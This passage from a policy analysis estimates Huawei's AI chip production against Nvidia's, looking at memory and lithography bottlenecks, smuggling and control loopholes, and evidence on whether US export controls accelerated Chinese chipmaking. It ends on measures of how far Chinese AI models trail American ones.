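Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth, which matters most for running finished models. The combined bandwidth of its 2026 chips is about 8% of Nvidia's total if every Nvidia chip is a B300, and less if many are the faster Rubin.

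The unit count is an estimate based on how much memory Huawei could obtain. It matches the 1.5 million shipments that the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei was expecting. But Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's expected revenue for 2026 at $12 billion, which would be only $8,000 per chip, while Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT. Huawei may charge far less for the 950PR, keep many chips for its own data centres, or sell fewer than 1.5 million.

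### Stockpiled dies and Korean memory

Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 depended heavily on foreign parts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis study, estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, while CSIS reported over 2 million. At two dies per chip, the higher figure is enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis also believed that Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC.

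China had also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. More than half arrived in the rush of December 2024, before suppliers had to comply with the HBM rule. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) points out that American officials had been signalling the rule for nine months, so buyers had needed no inside information to start earlier.

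Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of this stock in 2026. Its estimate of that year's production breaks down as follows (H100e figures are the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed).

| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 330,000 |
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 390,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 125,000 |
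| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |

About 40% of the computing power in Huawei's 2026 chips therefore depends on foreign memory, and only 14% on Chinese HBM. The smuggled share is the least certain. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly sent HBM to China, and calls the estimate highly speculative.

### Printing the dies at SMIC

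SMIC relies on multi-patterning to print Ascend dies with DUV machines. A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so finest layers need two to four exposures each. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, estimates that this takes one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV. Each extra exposure also raises the risk of misaligning the pattern and ruining the die. Blablová and Rahman cited reports that SMIC's 7-nanometre yields were below 50%, against about 90% at TSMC.

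Logic dies do not appear to be the main bottleneck in Chinese AI chip production in 2026, although AEI considers them the most consequential one. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need 2.1 million good dies. At the 50 good dies per wafer calculated above, that is about 43,000 wafers, or 3,600 a month. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Even if packaging ruins a fifth of the chips, the Ascends would need less than a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity. One of SMIC's 7-nanometre processes is running above 93% of capacity, but Huawei could divert wafers from its own phone chips.

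SMIC's manufacturing technology is a more serious constraint on chip quality. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC's twofold advantage to last until 2030, because both companies are improving. SMIC can make denser chips with DUV, but at a rising cost. AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%.

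A Chinese EUV machine would remove much of this handicap, but Epoch AI doesn't expect one before 2030. Copying ASML's version is extraordinarily hard. To produce the light, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Nearly every material absorbs that light, so the machine has to direct it with mirrors instead of lenses. The whole machine has more than 100,000 parts. Chinese toolmakers are still working on the previous generation, and SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion DUV machine designed for 28-nanometre chips. (Immersion machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines.)

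### Gaps in the lithography controls

SMIC got most of its DUV machines legally. Chinese companies accounted for 70% of ASML's sales of immersion machines in 2024, or about 90 machines by AEI's estimate. Existing rules depend largely on who the buyer is and what the buyer says the machine is for. A factory that isn't on a restricted list can order a machine for 28-nanometre chips and later use it to make 7-nanometre chips through multi-patterning.

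Differences between allied governments' export controls make it easier for China to get restricted chipmaking tools. The United States usually exempts Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from its rules and expects their governments to issue matching ones. Patel and colleagues found that the matching rules often came six months late or never, which gave Chinese factories time to order years' worth of equipment. Neither country had matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted tool could also reach China through a third country.

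AEI recommends restricting machines by what they can print, denying them to all of China instead of only to listed companies, and stopping ASML from servicing machines already there. The servicing ban would probably have the fastest effect. DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own engineers, and a Chinese factory that had stockpiled machines and spare parts would still need that maintenance. The ban is also the measure most likely to antagonise the Dutch government, and it would give Chinese engineers a strong reason to learn to maintain the machines themselves.

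A chip that combines an SMIC-made die with Chinese memory contains no foreign parts, but making it still requires foreign machines. If ASML stopped servicing its machines, Chinese production could suffer for years before domestic toolmakers could supply replacements.

### Memory from CXMT

Most researchers now think HBM limits Ascend production more than logic dies do. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97% of the world's HBM. China's main producer is CXMT, a maker of ordinary computer memory. Making HBM requires stacking memory dies and connecting them with thousands of tiny vertical wires, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. At the start of 2026, CXMT was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what Korean companies first made in 2016. It was also developing a version three to four years behind the leaders, according to AI Frontiers.

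SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so most of the capacity added in 2026 won't affect output until 2027. Epoch AI cuts its estimate for 2026 by a factor of four to account for this delay and the gradual build-up of capacity.

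Even this growth does little to raise Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. In 2026 Nvidia has access to about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computation per gigabyte, so Nvidia can produce nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei can with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 but Nvidia's advantage in computation per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, which would leave a total gap of about 100 times. Chinese HBM alone would then support about 1 million H100e a year, about eight times as much as in 2026 but only 1% of Nvidia's output.

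The 1% figure leaves out chips without HBM, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Including the 950PR, Chinese memory of all kinds supports about 520,000 H100e this year, or a little over 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's published plans to 2029 include no further chips of this type, though a severe shortage could change those plans.

The controls on HBM also have gaps. The United States put CXMT on a list that affects only military purchasing and left it off the Entity List. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earned 45% of its revenue in China. CXMT has probably stockpiled enough equipment to expand through 2026 or 2027. In addition, the December 2024 rule covered loose stacks of HBM but not HBM already attached to a processor. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this by lightly attaching Samsung memory to very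 simple chips so that buyers in China could remove it.

Smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) helps Huawei more than its quantity suggests, because Huawei has processor dies it can't use without more memory. But Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers could provide in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

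### Packaging and larger systems

Packaging is China's strongest step in chipmaking. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and Huawei now depends on them for most of its planned improvement. Huawei wants the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to be four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20%. The rest has to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. Each added die makes a failure more likely and more expensive, since one bad connection can waste several good dies and all the memory beside them.

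Huawei also plans to stack logic dies in its AI chips from 2030, using a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. Export controls don't cover most of the tools for joining two layers, but they restrict some of those needed for higher yields and a third layer. Nvidia is expected to stack dies by 2028, on a much denser process.

Huawei compensates for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while a comparable Nvidia system links 72 chips. SemiAnalysis found that each Huawei chip is only a third as fast as Nvidia's, but the Huawei system has five times as many and almost twice the total computing power. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 of these systems (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026).

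This is impressive engineering, and it solves the quality problem for any one customer, but it uses more chips, which China lacks. The next model will be larger, connecting 8,192 chips, but distant chips will have to share links, so performance will depend on how well programmers keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

### The data centre at Horinger

Satellite images help check these production estimates. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100e and its cost at $6.4 billion. Researchers measured the rooftop cooling equipment, worked out how much power it could support, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales. They concluded that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

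Epoch AI found that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The site has room and power for more chips than Huawei has installed, so electricity isn't limiting its capacity.

In August 2024, the world's largest site, a Google data centre, had 80,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. Horinger reached that level two years later. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028. Colossus 1 had passed that level by February 2025, so the lag would grow to about three years. A second Huawei campus, at Wuhu, is planned to have about 151,000 H100e in December 2027. Chinese companies can still spread work across several sites, but a very large training run is easier in one place.

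### Running models on Ascends

DeepSeek has moved furthest in replacing Nvidia chips for answering users' queries. People familiar with the project told Bloomberg that the company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, 2026). That is twice the number of 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates will use smuggled memory and half of all those it expects in 2026, so DeepSeek may have to wait for some of them.

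On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published results from its live service. These are unusually good evidence because most claims about Chinese chips rest on specifications. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reported that a Huawei 950DT running DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model earned about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, 37% of what a rival chip earned. Users waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to start, compared with 205 on the rival. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* identifies the rival as an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

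An Ascend with about a sixth of a Blackwell's 8-bit speed can earn more than a third as much because writing an answer depends heavily on memory bandwidth. For each new token (a word or part of one), the chip rereads much of the model from memory but does relatively little arithmetic. The Ascend 950DT has half of a Blackwell's memory bandwidth. It is about three times slower than a Blackwell at reading the user's prompt, which takes more arithmetic.

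Much of the difference came from software. Programmers have spent nearly two decades refining CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Developers often describe Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as unstable and badly documented. After DeepSeek rewrote its own programs for the Ascend and spread the model over 64 chips instead of 32, each chip produced 2.75 times as many tokens. DeepSeek has published the code, so other companies can skip part of that work, although those with differently designed models may gain less.

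DeepSeek did not disclose what the chips cost, but at Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for a Blackwell, a rough estimate is that the Ascend earns 74% as much per dollar spent on chips. Leaving aside servers and electricity, the Ascend becomes the better buy for this kind of work when smugglers charge more than about 35% above the normal price for a Blackwell, and many charge more than that. For running models, Chinese chips are therefore already a commercial substitute for smuggled ones, and the main limit is how many Huawei can make.

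### Training models on Ascends

DeepSeek has no plans to use the 160,000 chips for training. Training requires far more arithmetic for each byte of memory traffic than running models does. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of three to five Ascends when running models and eight to ten when training them.

Few Chinese developers have switched to Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu, that disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips in its technical documents. Others may have done so without disclosing it, since at least 40% of leading models come with no information about hardware. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for part of the training of its V4 model,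 but that part may have been only the later refinement, much of which consists of running the model and scoring its answers.

The best evidence that China can train a large model without Nvidia comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. It says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham checked whether this was possible. The usual rule is that training takes six operations for every active parameter (a learned number the model uses for a given token) and every token of training text. LongCat has about 48 billion active parameters and learned from 35 trillion tokens, so it needed

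6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25 operations

Meituan said its chips had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which suggests something like the Ascend 910B. If the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed, as Huawei has reported for one of its own training runs, training would take about 33 days, including interruptions. Meituan's account is therefore plausible, though the company has not published the actual duration or failure rate. LongCat performs at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models.

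China could also train a stronger model. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days, while the same number of GB300s would take five days. The final run may account for only a fifth of the compute a developer uses on a model, and experiments and failed attempts use the rest. A laboratory would therefore need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year. That is 3% to 7% of Huawei's 2026 production, so China could supply several such projects if it left fewer chips for other uses.

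### Past forecasts and the outlook to 2030

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how many chips Huawei would make. Blablová and Rahman reported in July 2025 that the company was aiming for 400,000 chips that year, but they thought it might make fewer.

| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast | Result or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported target, July 2025 | Ascends in 2025 | 400,000 | About 812,000 |
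| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Ascends in 2025 | 805,000 | About 812,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Ascends in 2026, without smuggling | About 300,000 | 1.5 million, including some smuggled memory |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Chips that Chinese HBM could support in 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 240,000 |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | Chips that Chinese HBM could support in 2026 | 600,000 | 240,000 |

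Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2025 was nearly right, but they made it when most of the year was over. For 2026, they were right about Chinese HBM but overestimated how much Huawei needed it. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for running leading models at scale, and Huawei then designed the 950PR around it. The foreign stockpile also lasted longer than they expected. Grunewald made a similar error. His forecast for 2026 implied only about 200,000 H100e from Ascends, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate.

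These misses are a reason to be cautious about the 1% forecast for 2028, because Huawei may find another way around the memory shortage. But even if the forecast is too low by a factor of five, the size of Patel's error for 2026, Huawei's share would be 5%, which still leaves a large gap.

Some sceptics, on the other hand, have exaggerated how far Huawei is behind Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations claimed that Huawei would still make less than half as much as Nvidia even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. On Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase from 2026 would bring Huawei's production to 88 million H100e, almost four times what Nvidia is making this year.

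Huawei has made the most optimistic claims. In August 2025 one of its executives said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Production since then does not support this, but Huawei's engineers have been ahead of schedule. At its September 2026 conference the company said that the Ascend 960, with twice the performance of the 950, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Epoch AI had projected that Nvidia's lead per chip would widen to about 17.5 times in 2027. If the 960 arrives in quantity on the new date, the lead would be closer to 9 times.

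SMIC reportedly wants to raise its production of 7- and 5-nanometre chips to 100,000 wafers a month within two years and to 500,000 by 2030. Without more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), much of that capacity couldn't be used for AI chips. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM for every die, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 3.8 million H100s and more than four times Huawei's estimated output.

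Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 if Chinese memory makers beat most forecasts and expand their HBM capacity 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. That output would still be less than Nvidia's in 2026.

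## Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Huawei made more AI chips in 2026 than several forecasters had expected, and critics of the controls say the controls are partly responsible. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia need another supplier, so a ban on foreign chips increases demand for Chinese ones. If this effect is large, controls that slow Chinese AI developers now could leave the United States facing a stronger Chinese chip industry later.

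There is fairly good evidence that the controls raised Chinese investment in chipmaking. The evidence on whether they have already raised output is ambiguous, and the claim that they will help China catch up with foreign chipmakers sooner rests almost entirely on forecasts.

### The critics' case and the reply

ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues that the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to replace American suppliers and a bigger market in which to do it. Its main example is Huawei, which moved production of its Ascend chips to mainland China after losing access to TSMC. But the example supports defenders of the controls at least as well, because by ITIF's own account the move took two years and brought only a slight improvement, and Huawei was still getting some dies from TSMC.

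ITIF does support restrictions on chipmaking tools, arguing that it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". It wants to let Nvidia compete for Huawei's customers while keeping the best tools out of Chinese factories.

In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo, a consultant on China, objects that the controls are too broad. The title refers to the Biden administration's promise to guard a few vital technologies closely and leave the rest alone. Triolo points out that the 2022 rule treated 14- and 16-nanometre chips as advanced when leading manufacturers were already making 7- and 5-nanometre ones. A broader rule leaves more of the market to Chinese suppliers. Triolo says Chinese toolmakers have improved enough to compete with American ones outside China. American companies also know less about that progress because the rules made them withdraw staff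 from Chinese factories.

According to a reply to Triolo, also published by the Asia Society, China has sought self-sufficiency since 2014, and the controls forced its companies to adopt worse products at a critical time. Selling Nvidia chips to Chinese laboratories would also, according to the reply, free Huawei's scarce chips for export. This is a problem for ITIF's argument because, if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, competition from Nvidia would reduce its prices and perhaps its plans for new factories, but would have little effect on its current output.

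### State funding before and after 2022

China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the controls, so the question is how much the controls added to it. According to ITIF, Beijing's main chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan released in 2015 and quoted by FDD, called for breakthroughs in Chinese-designed chips and packaging.

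The second round, in 2019, was 47% larger than the first, and the third, in 2024, was 69% larger than the second. Had the third also grown by 47%, it would have been about 299 billion yuan, so the faster growth added about 45 billion yuan, or $6 billion. This is a very rough guide to the effect of the 2022 controls, because it relies on the sizes of only three rounds and the 2019 round may already have been a response to American pressure on Huawei.

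The Big Fund is also only part of China's state spending on chips. Chris Miller of Tufts University, whom ITIF quotes, thinks all levels of Chinese government together have probably invested the equivalent of the CHIPS Act, America's 2022 chip subsidy law, almost every year since 2014. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports $1.8 billion in direct subsidies to 190 publicly traded chipmakers in 2022, and about $7.1 billion from state-backed investors for the memory maker YMTC alone. If Miller is right, China was already spending so much that a few billion dollars more would be hard to detect.

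The controls may have changed how Beijing spends its chip money more than how much it spends. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Beijing used to concentrate on manufacturing because it assumed that Chinese companies could keep buying Western technology, but it now puts much more into research. This shift is easier to attribute to the controls than the Big Fund's growth is, because it makes sense mainly for a government that no longer trusts its suppliers.

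More money need not produce more chips, either. The Asia Society reply says China has lost billions to waste and fraud.

### What happened to Chinese companies

The strongest evidence that controls stimulate research comes from a 2007 BIS rule that restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. BIS had proposed to cover 77 types of product but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the ones BIS dropped.

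The rule cut the affected companies' imports of the restricted goods from the United States by 89.5% and from all countries by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the loss. The affected companies' research spending then rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3% compared with the other group. Related patent applications more than quadrupled among Chinese companies that supplied the affected companies with the restricted goods.

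The comparison is good but imperfect. BIS chose which products to drop partly by checking whether China could buy them elsewhere, so importers of those products may have differed from the affected companies in other ways. Another limitation is that patents and research budgets measure effort, and a company that has lost an important component may need to do more research just to keep making what it made before.

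Other studies have looked at Chinese companies that BIS put on its Entity List or similar lists. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024) tracked how these companies changed suppliers. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, World Bank, 2024) matched blacklisted companies with others that had similar patent records. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examined company accounts, and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covered companies on mainland stock exchanges.

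| Study | Period | Change after blacklisting, relative to other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Crosignani and colleagues | Data to 2023 | 49% to 60% more new Chinese suppliers; 70% to 76% more broken ties with American suppliers |
| Cao and colleagues | Companies blacklisted 2013–2019 | Patent applications down 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality |
| Albertson and colleagues | 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, employment down 33%, assets down 36% |
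| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | 2017–2022 | Patent applications and research spending up |

The studies' findings on patents conflict, and Cao and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They found that patenting fell only among blacklisted companies that had previously worked with American inventors, while the others filed more patents than before. Losing an American product seems to encourage research, while losing American colleagues makes it less productive. This resembles the trade-off in Ma and colleagues' model, where weaker competition and lost learning have opposite effects. Albertson and colleagues cite four papers that found more innovation after blacklisting, so the World Bank result is in the minority.

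It is less clear which companies do the extra research. Liu and colleagues found the increase mainly in private companies, but *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, which studied Entity List cases, found that state-owned companies led it. This may be because Beijing directed more of the companies' response to the later controls than of their response to the 2007 rule.

The fall in revenue is very large, but Albertson and colleagues found no significant effect on solvency, so the average blacklisted company shrank without becoming much more likely to fail. They could not observe whether companies moved business to new affiliates. If many did, as smugglers do when BIS blacklists a shell company, the 58% fall overstates the damage.

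The switch to Chinese suppliers is direct evidence of substitution, although the supplier data do not measure how good the replacements were. Chinese companies also bought from sellers in allied countries. Crosignani and colleagues found that revenue at allied-country companies that supplied blacklisted Chinese customers rose by 14% to 17% relative to similar companies. They cite ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese chipmakers until the Dutch government restricted the sales. Some of the substitution that critics attribute to Chinese industry therefore came from companies in allied countries, and a better coordinated policy could have limited it.

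*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that patent applications from the United States in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields. The drop could help Chinese companies, because an invention without a Chinese patent is generally free to use in China.

### Costs to American suppliers

Critics also argue that the controls weaken the United States in its competition with China, because lost Chinese sales would have paid for research. Crosignani and colleagues examined 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS blacklisted between 2010 and 2022. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than expected within 20 trading days, an average loss of $857 million in market value per company and $130 billion in total. Their revenue later fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% compared with similar exporters, but they did not cut capital spending.

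The suppliers also retreated from Chinese customers that BIS had not blacklisted. They ended 50% to 75% more of these relationships than similar companies did, and started about 40% fewer new ones in China. (The paper's text gives a fall of 60% to 68% in new relationships, but its coefficients imply 38% to 41%.) They probably feared that these customers would resell goods to blacklisted companies, or that BIS would blacklist them next. Such caution makes diversion harder, but it also leaves more of the Chinese market to domestic suppliers than the rules alone would. Over the next three years, the American suppliers did not make up for the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

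These figures cover many industries and mostly describe the period before the 2022 chip rules. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at 30 leading American and allied chip companies. Those affected by the 2022 rules spent 68% more on research in the following two years than in the previous two, compared with 27% more at unaffected companies. The controls are unlikely to have caused that increase, because the affected companies were the ones selling AI chips or the tools to make them just as demand for AI took off. The study found no sign that the controls had reduced research, but it cannot show whether these companies would have done more if they had kept all their Chinese customers.

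$130 billion is a small sum for Nvidia, which FDD valued at about $4 trillion in September 2025. American toolmakers are more exposed, because Chinese factories are among their biggest customers and Chinese toolmakers are trying to replace them. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* concludes that the controls held China back in the short term, but that within a few years the costs to American industry may harm security more than the controls help it.

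*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), an ITIF study, models a complete end to American chip sales to China, which goes much further than the actual controls. It estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would together gain $62 billion. The model therefore suggests that a break with American suppliers would at first bring Chinese chipmakers little new business, though they would gain more if allied governments imposed the same ban.

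### The rare-earth restrictions of 2010

China has also restricted exports of rare earths, and economists have had longer to measure the results. These 17 metallic elements are used in magnets, catalysts and many electronic products, usually in tiny amounts, and are hard to replace. In July 2010 China, which then mined almost all of the world's supply, cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%. Prices rose 10- to 45-fold. China dropped the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

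Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, estimated how much each manufacturing industry depended on rare earths and how easily it could do without them. They used a language model to identify patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4% more of these patents after China restricted rare earth exports in 2010. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, relative to less exposed industries and the years before 2010. Neither increase appeared in China, where rare earths remained plentiful.

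The restrictions thus failed to hold back the foreign industries that used rare earths. In the economists' model, those industries shrink at first, but innovation later removes almost all the economic loss to other countries. This is a discouraging precedent for American policy, but it concerns companies that *used* the restricted product. Their closest equivalents today are Chinese AI developers who write more efficient algorithms or spread a model over many weak chips, as DeepSeek did.

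Mines and processing plants outside China are the rare-earth equivalent of Chinese chip factories, and they developed slowly after China restricted exports. An Australian company opened a processing plant in Malaysia in 2013. The main American mine, Mountain Pass, reopened, went bankrupt in 2015 and resumed work only in 2018. China still does about 60% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of the processing. Fifteen years after the first restrictions, it could again threaten foreign manufacturers by requiring export licences.

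Triolo counts those licences, which Beijing introduced in April 2025, among the harmful effects of American chip controls. Alfaro and colleagues describe them as a response to President Trump's tariffs. Triolo expects the United States to need many years and hundreds of billions of dollars to replace even part of the Chinese supply of rare earths. This fits badly with his argument that cutting off a country's supply quickly produces domestic alternatives. China has a larger industrial programme for chips than the United States had for rare earths, but an AI chip is far harder to make than a refined metal.

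The failure of the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine offers some support for ITIF's policy of selling chips to China. Rare-earth prices had fallen well below their 2011 peak by the time the mine went bankrupt, and new rare-earth patents dwindled after China lifted its quotas. Cheap imports can evidently weaken efforts to replace them. But Beijing can refuse imported chips, as it did with most of the H200s that Washington was willing to license.

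### Output so far

Chinese chip production has grown a great deal since 2022, but so has demand. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after BIS issued its first broad rule, and the boom that followed would have brought Huawei customers even without the controls. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* attributes the spread of Chinese AI chips to public investment and government purchasing rules as well as to fear of losing foreign supplies. Comparing production before and after the controls can't separate their effect from these other causes.

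Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking depends on how many chips China would have made without them, which nobody can observe. That number is also hard to estimate because controls on finished chips raise demand for Chinese chips, while controls on tools and memory limit the supply. Without any controls, Huawei could have bought all the memory it could afford, and TSMC might still be making its dies, but Chinese customers could have bought Nvidia's best chips instead. If only finished chips had been banned, Huawei would have had both the customers and the means to supply them. Under the actual rules, it has customers but not enough memory.

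SemiAnalysis's figures imply that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory kept Huawei's 2026 output to less than a quarter of what it could have been. The wider controls have therefore probably made Chinese production much lower than it would have been under a ban on chips alone. However, the world supply of this memory is tight, so Huawei might not have been able to buy enough even without the controls.

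Compared with having no controls, the controls could have either raised or lowered Huawei's output. They raised it if, without them, Huawei would have sold less than about a quarter of the chips it could have made. That is plausible, because Chinese developers strongly preferred Nvidia. But even then, China as a whole would have had more compute without the controls, because its companies would have bought better chips instead of Huawei's.

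Short-term harm to particular factories is better documented. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that SMIC warned in early 2023 of a delay of one or two quarters at a $7.6 billion plant because it could not get key equipment. YMTC was reportedly laying off a tenth of its staff, but ITIF says it now makes memory chips comparable to those of its Korean rivals, so the setback did not last. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls* mentions CXMT's rise from almost nothing to 5% of the world memory market in five years, but this is a weaker example for the critics because CXMT was never on the Entity List.

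### When China might catch up

The controls would bring parity sooner only if they sped up Chinese progress enough to outweigh the initial setback. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese chipmaking was six years behind in 2022 and closing the gap by half a year every year. It would catch up in 12 years. If the controls set it back by two years, the gap would be eight years, and it would have to close a third faster for China to catch up on the same date. In general, parity comes sooner only if the percentage increase in the rate of catching up is larger than the setback as a percentage of the original gap.

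A gain of that size is possible. If catch-up became 49% faster, matching the rise in research spending after the 2007 rule, China would draw level in 10.7 years instead of 12. If the speedup were only half that, China would need 12.9 years. The smaller speedup seems more realistic, because speed rarely rises as much as research spending, particularly when engineers cannot buy the best tools. Even with the larger speedup, China would be further behind than without the controls for the first eight years, until about the end of 2030.

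The critics' best long-term argument is that a ban on tools protects Chinese toolmakers, just as a ban on chips protects Chinese chipmakers. While Chinese factories could buy from ASML, they had little reason to try an inferior Chinese lithography machine or help its maker improve it, but now they have one. BIS foresaw this and also restricted the components that toolmakers need. However, patents surged among suppliers after the 2007 rule, which suggests that companies further up the supply chain may respond most strongly to controls.

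China's response to the controls has yet to produce a competitive lithography machine. In 2023 the country's leading lithography company was preparing to deliver equipment for 28-nanometre chips, and three years later SMIC was still testing a Chinese machine of that generation. Huawei's current chips still depend on machines that SMIC bought from abroad. Large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips on Chinese lithography machines would therefore be much stronger evidence for the critics' claim that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking than another rise in Huawei's sales.

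## How far Chinese models trail, and how much of the gap is due to chips

Supporters and critics of the controls both look for their effect in the performance of Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, practically matched Anthropic's best model at a fraction of the cost, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article. In late November, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on an index where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Neither comparison is enough to show whether the controls work, because the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and chips are only one of its causes.

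### Measures of the gap

Most researchers measure the capability lag, the time between the release of a leading model and that of the first rival to match it. Epoch AI calculates it from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). By that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. A later Epoch AI study compares open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, with closed ones, and finds an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two studies measure roughly the same gap.

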